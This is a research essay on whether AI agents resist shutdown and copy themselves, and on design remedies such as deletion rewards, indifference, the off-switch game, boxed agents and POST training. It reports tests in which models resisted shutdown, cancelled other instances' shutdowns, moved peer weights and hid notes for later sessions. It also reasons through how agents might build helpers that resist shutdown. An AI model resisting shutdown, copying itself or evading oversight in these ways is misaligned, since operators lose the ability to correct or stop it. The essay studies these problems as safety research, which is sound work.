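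Neither a copy-centred nor a slot-centred agent counts the rewards of an unrelated model. Either could still protect a peer whose help raised its own reward, and the models did protect cooperative peers more often. But they also protected peers that they recognised as uncooperative, which this account doesn't explain. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, some agents defended an ordinary tool, which suggests that a model can resist the removal of something it doesn't treat as part of itself.

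In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

The stored weights could serve as a backup for an agent that counts later runs of them as its own future, but the promise is only to store them, not to run them again. An agent that counts only the continuation of its present conversation gains nothing, because the weights don't contain the conversation. The lower resistance to a restricted mode gives some reason to think that agents resist less when the outcome is less final, but an agent in that mode also keeps running, unlike one whose weights are only stored. Researchers could easily test the promise's effect by telling only some models about it and comparing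 how they respond to retirement.

### Are models able and inclined to copy themselves?

Many tests of copying measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to choose. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which models extracted weights, acquired resources and deployed computing power when researchers prompted or equipped them to do so. Since those benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, present models can probably do more. But these tests don't show whether a model would copy itself if it had ordinary alternatives and had been told not to.

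Zhang and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which agents copied themselves to another server before a scheduled shutdown. Its prompts pushed the agents strongly towards their goals, so Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class it as a test of ability rather than inclination. The experiments on how models treat other models are better evidence of inclination, because some models moved another model's weights to a different server without being told to protect it.

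In a milder form of copying, an agent saves only its memory. In one task, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave a customer support agent an official queue for handing work to the next shift, but it could also leave hidden notes for its own later sessions. The ten models left such notes in at most 13 of 240 runs. The notes would save some of what the agent had learned, but whatever read them later would have none of the agent's other memories.

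In all these experiments, copying saves something that is about to disappear. In theory, an agent can also gain from copying itself when nothing threatens it, for example if it adds up its copies' rewards and has enough work for two. Testing this would mean offering a model a higher total score for running as two agents, without any threat of deletion.

Coding agents start other instances of their own model to help with large tasks, usually with their operators' permission. A new instance has the same weights but typically begins with only the instructions it receives, so it isn't a direct copy in Orseau's sense. It is closer to a helper that AIXI might make to raise its own reward.

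In some of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, agents had to shut down a subagent or another instance of the same model. In 70% of the cases where the agents resisted, they intervened directly, for example by cancelling the shutdown. They may have been keeping a useful helper or treating the other instance as part of themselves. Asking the same agents to shut down an equally useful assistant built on a different model would help distinguish between these explanations.

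## Can the incentive be removed by design, and does the remedy survive copying?

Telling a model to allow shutdown often works, but it may not remove the model's reason to resist. A designer who can shape what an agent values could try to remove that reason. An agent that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.9 values continuing at 10 and deletion at 0, so it will give up some reward to keep running. A remedy can change either value or the way the agent compares them.

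### Rewarding deletion

The simplest remedy is to give the agent a one-off reward when it is deleted. If the agent earns 1 per step and continuing is worth 10, a deletion reward of 10 means it gains nothing by preventing or causing its deletion. But if it then finds work that earns 1.2 per step, continuing is worth 12 and it resists deletion. If its work falls to 0.8 per step, continuing is worth 8 and it seeks deletion. A fixed reward therefore makes the agent indifferent to deletion at only one level of earnings.

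Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an agent only negative rewards, which makes it prefer death (Theorem 8). While it cannot delete itself, it still has a reason to work well. If good work earns −0.2 per step and bad work −0.7, for example, they are worth −2 and −7 in total. Once the agent is competent enough to delete itself, it does so instead of improving itself further. This would act as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops a system when it becomes dangerous. Other tripwires need an explicit condition that the agent must not violate, which a sufficiently intelligent agent might get around. This one needs no such condition because the agent already prefers to stop.

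Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. The agent that earns −0.2 per step would accept any one-off penalty smaller than 2 to be deleted immediately, even if that meant alarming people into destroying the machine. Whether an agent can delete itself is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is, because a harmless agent might find the right command on its first day and a dangerous one might have no access to its own files. The maximum possible reward must also be strictly below 0, or the tripwire would fail for an agent that could set its own reward.

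Goldstein and Robinson (2025) propose using a similar preference. The only final goal of their shutdown-seeking AI is to be shut down, and it does useful work to achieve this. If shutdown is worth 100 and the operators grant it after 20 steps of work, then at γ = 0.9 it is worth about 12 at the start. If the agent could frighten the operators into shutting it down after two steps, shutdown would be worth 81.

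Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the requirement not to cause it, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This reasoning is fair for an agent that is about to do harm anyway, but not for one that threatens harm in order to be shut down.

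### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong's proposal replaces the fixed reward with a correcting term that varies so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as continuing. When continuing is worth 10, the term adds 10 to the utility of shutting down, and when better work raises the value of continuing to 12, the term rises to 12. The agent would then not give up anything to prevent or cause a shutdown.

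Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, objects that an indifferent agent behaves as if it were certain never to be shut down. Suppose an agent can give up a reward of 1 now to get 5 at the next step, but there is a 90% chance that the operators will shut it down first. An ordinary agent with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45, which is less than 1, so it declines. The indifferent agent receives the value of continuing even if it shuts down, so it values the later reward at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and accepts.

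For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to keep its off switch working. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) sets a stricter standard than indifference. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or shut it down, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system evolves. An indifferent agent meets part of the first condition, but it would not give up 0.01 of reward to repair a shutdown button. Operators could maintain the button themselves, or they could reward the agent for passing regular tests of it, which works only if passing honestly is easier than faking a pass.

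### Making the agent uncertain about its goal

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an agent that takes a request to shut down as evidence that shutting down would best achieve its goal. Suppose the agent wants whatever is best for a particular person, and thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to that person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 4, and shutting down has a value of 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good and will use the off switch only when it is bad, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent would therefore give up as much as 3 to keep the switch working.

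This incentive disappears as the agent becomes more certain, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 7 − 10e, which is better than acting without permission only if e is below 0.3. An agent that is 90% sure of its plan would defer only to someone who is wrong less than 10% of the time.

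Private information can cause the same problem. If the agent has seen proof that its plan is good but cannot show that proof to the person, it may learn nothing new from a shutdown request. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies how private information affects shutdown incentives. It notes that the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything a person wants, so an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise them may be worrying.

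Thorstad replies that an agent doesn't need to be perfectly aligned to respond to an emphatic warning. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to each option in a game of this kind. One of its conditions is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about tasks should be independent of each other. This rules out an agent that prefers to obey the switch during dull work and to block it during important work.

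None of this helps with a pure reward maximiser that can already predict its reward. For any of this to help, the agent must be uncertain about something that the person knows better, and its objective must depend on that thing rather than on the reward signal.

### Ending the agent's interest early

An agent that counts only the rewards of its current episode gains nothing by surviving past the episode's end. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines such an agent with a physical barrier. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent can affect the outside world only after that, when it has already received all the rewards it counts.

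An ordinary AIXI in the same room would have a reason to plan further ahead. As Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter explain in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), it would probably learn that its reward depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain computer. If it found a way to take over the world and control those keys, it would do so.

The boxed agent can still lose the remaining rewards of its current episode. The safety result is also only asymptotic. Under a formal assumption, the agent eventually learns that events outside the room don't affect its rewards, but before then it might believe they do. The proof requires a version of AIXI's simplicity preference that limits how much information a hypothesis can store. The full algorithm would need far too much computing power to run.

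Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent in a sealed room could still be useful, because it could propose medical treatments or research plans for people to assess. Like the earlier agent Mentee, it learns from a human mentor and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to do much better.

The myopic training in *MONA* does not require keeping the agent in a sealed room. It leaves out the later rewards that the agent would lose if it were deleted, unless the overseer's approval reintroduces them.

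### Removing preferences between lifetimes

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition abbreviated as POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent can prefer earning 5 to earning 3 over ten steps, but it has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any fifty-step one. Adding 1 to the rewards of the ten-step trajectory doesn't change this, whereas an agent with Armstrong's indifference values the two options equally and would prefer whichever one was made slightly better.

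Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown half the time, even though it chooses at random between two fixed lifetimes. A competent agent never treats any lifetime as impossible, so resisting shutdown changes only how likely each lifetime is. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give up anything to change their odds, just as someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream a wheel selects will not bribe the seller to bias it. It follows that the agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything to make one lifetime more likely than another.

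In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can give up one paperclip to make a longer life more likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of running for two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible lifetime, finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, and allows it. An impatient reward maximiser will still interfere if doing so uses few enough resources, but a neutral agent will allow shutdown if resisting uses any at all. Thornley thinks that resisting almost always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have put towards its goal.

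Neutrality doesn't rule out resistance if an agent would take surviving after it resisted as evidence that it is powerful and will achieve a great deal. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with less effort would be even better evidence of its power.

Neutral agents can be reckless because they ignore how their actions affect their chance of being shut down. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it survives, it earns another $100. Honest work brings $100 on average and stealing brings $3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing brings $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike stealing.

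Thorstad compares this reasoning to the argument that you shouldn't pay tax because, whether or not you end up in jail, you would be better off if you hadn't paid. That argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In the same way, a neutral agent ignores that a longer life would let it do more good, and there is no limit to how much good can be lost this way. Thornley replies that such reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes, and a POST agent has no preference between lifetimes. This defends the agent's consistency, but its users still lose the good it could have done.

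Thornley and others developed a reward function called DReST to train this behaviour. An agent plays the same small grid world many times, collecting coins, and can press a button to delay its shutdown. If it chooses one lifetime more often than the others, coins collected during that lifetime bring less reward. It therefore earns the most reward by varying its lifetime at random and collecting as many coins as it can each time. In 2025, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reported that simple agents learned to do this.

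In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. In unfamiliar grids, two kinds of network scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, on a scale where 1 means choosing each lifetime equally often. The networks also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available in their chosen lifetime than agents with ordinary training. The coin measure leaves out the loss Thorstad described, since an agent that chooses a short life can get the maximum score while missing all the coins that a longer one would bring.

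In results posted in July 2026, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the training also made two small language models less likely to pay to delay their shutdown, though both still sometimes did. Thornley thinks POST will be easier to instil in advanced agents than good goals, because the condition is simple and trainers can easily observe how long an agent runs, but this is uncertain.

### Does the remedy cover one copy or all of them?

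Thornley has written about copies and helpers, but for the other remedies most answers have to be worked out from the definitions.

Rewarding deletion can give an agent a reason to make copies of itself just to have them deleted. Suppose each deletion brings a reward of 12, the agent adds up its copies' rewards, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. A copy that the operators delete at the next step is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while one that works forever for a reward of 1 per step is worth 9. A shutdown-seeking agent that is satisfied when any copy shuts down could sacrifice one copy and keep running.

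With the tripwire, an agent that summed rewards across its copies would still count the negative rewards of any copies that remained after it deleted itself, so it would have a reason to destroy them and any backups first. An agent that counted only its own process's rewards would delete itself and leave the other copies running.

Armstrong's correcting term has to match the value that a particular shutdown removes. If a summing agent has two copies worth 10 each and the button stops only one, the term should be 10. Setting it at 20, the value of both, would give the agent a reason to have the button pressed.

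The off-switch game handles copying better, because the agent cares about the person's interests and not its own survival. If the person stops one copy because the plan is harmful, the other copies learn that they should stop too, but if the person only wants to free up a server, the other copies learn no reason to stop.

In the boxed design, an agent loses nothing if operators delete it or any of its copies between episodes. If they delete one copy during an episode, that copy loses only its own remaining rewards.

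### Helpers without the same restraint

An agent that accepts its own shutdown might still build a helper that doesn't. Thornley argues that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral about shutdown. To make a capable helper that wasn't neutral, the agent would have to change the copy's parameters, probably by training it, and would then have its own problem of getting the helper to do what it wants. People could also watch for such attempts more easily than for every possible kind of resistance.

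In a comment on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Thornley concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't make helpers. The agent would make them if doing so looked good enough for every possible lifetime. But it would not give up anything to hide them, so people would probably notice.

In one of Thornley's examples, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin lands heads. The agent earns $2 before the toss takes effect, and after heads it can earn another $3 if it is still running, which the robot makes more likely. The robot raises the agent's average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 in futures where the agent survives to the last step, and makes no difference in those where it shuts down earlier. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. It won't build the robot for $1, because it would lose $1 in the shorter life and have no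 net gain in the longer one. If it gave the two lifetimes equal weight, it would pay up to about $0.42.

Costs that low are realistic for software. The agent also doesn't have to train a helper if it can rent another company's model that never had the DReST training. Thornley's argument about exact copies is therefore less reassuring about hiring than about copying.

A copy of an agent keeps a restraint only if the restraint is part of what is copied. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) tries to make a small model accept shutdown by changing its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. This changed the model's answer in only 2 of 96 new shutdown scenarios. A copy of the weights would not include the steering, but it would include the effects of DReST training, which alters the weights.

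The other remedies give an agent different reasons when it builds a helper:

- An agent with the tripwire has a reason to build a helper that can delete it. Once deleted, it has no further interest in what the helper does.
- An indifferent agent has no reason to give its helper an off switch, so it would leave one out to save a trivial amount of reward. Soares and colleagues' fourth condition is meant to prevent this kind of loss of control.
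- The uncertain agent has a reason to make its helper defer to people. In the earlier example, a helper that carried out the plan regardless would be worth 4 and one that obeyed the off switch would be worth 7.
- The boxed agent cannot start a helper outside the room in time to benefit. Without the room, even an agent with γ = 0 might start one that raised its present reward, and nothing in its goal would make it stop the helper afterwards.

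Of these agents, only the one that is uncertain about what people want has a positive reason to pass on the restraint, and it loses that reason as it becomes sure.

### How long is a life that divides?

Thornley measures the length of a life by when the agent receives a particular shutdown signal, and never receiving it counts as a length too. A car that wrecks a robot doesn't send the signal, so a life in which the robot is wrecked can have the same length as one in which it isn't. A neutral robot can therefore prefer not to be wrecked, and look both ways before crossing a road.

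The same definition means that a neutral agent may resist deletion if somebody wipes its disk without first sending the shutdown signal. To avoid this, operators would have to shut it down properly before erasing anything.

Copying makes the length of a life ambiguous. Suppose the original will receive the signal at step 5 and its copy at step 50, and the agent adds up the rewards of both. If a life lasts until both have received the signal, its length is 50. Delaying the original's shutdown to step 20 leaves that length unchanged and adds 15 steps of reward, so the agent would give up some reward to delay it. If a life ends when either one first receives the signal, its length is 5, and the agent would give up some reward to keep the copy running beyond step 50.

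A stricter definition would treat the length as a list of every copy's shutdown time, here 5 and 50. The agent would then prefer one future to another only if both contained the same number of copies and each copy shut down at the same time in both. It would not give up anything to delay a copy's shutdown or to make another copy. But it would also refuse to make even a small sacrifice to start a copy that its operators needed, unless they separately trained it to follow such requests.
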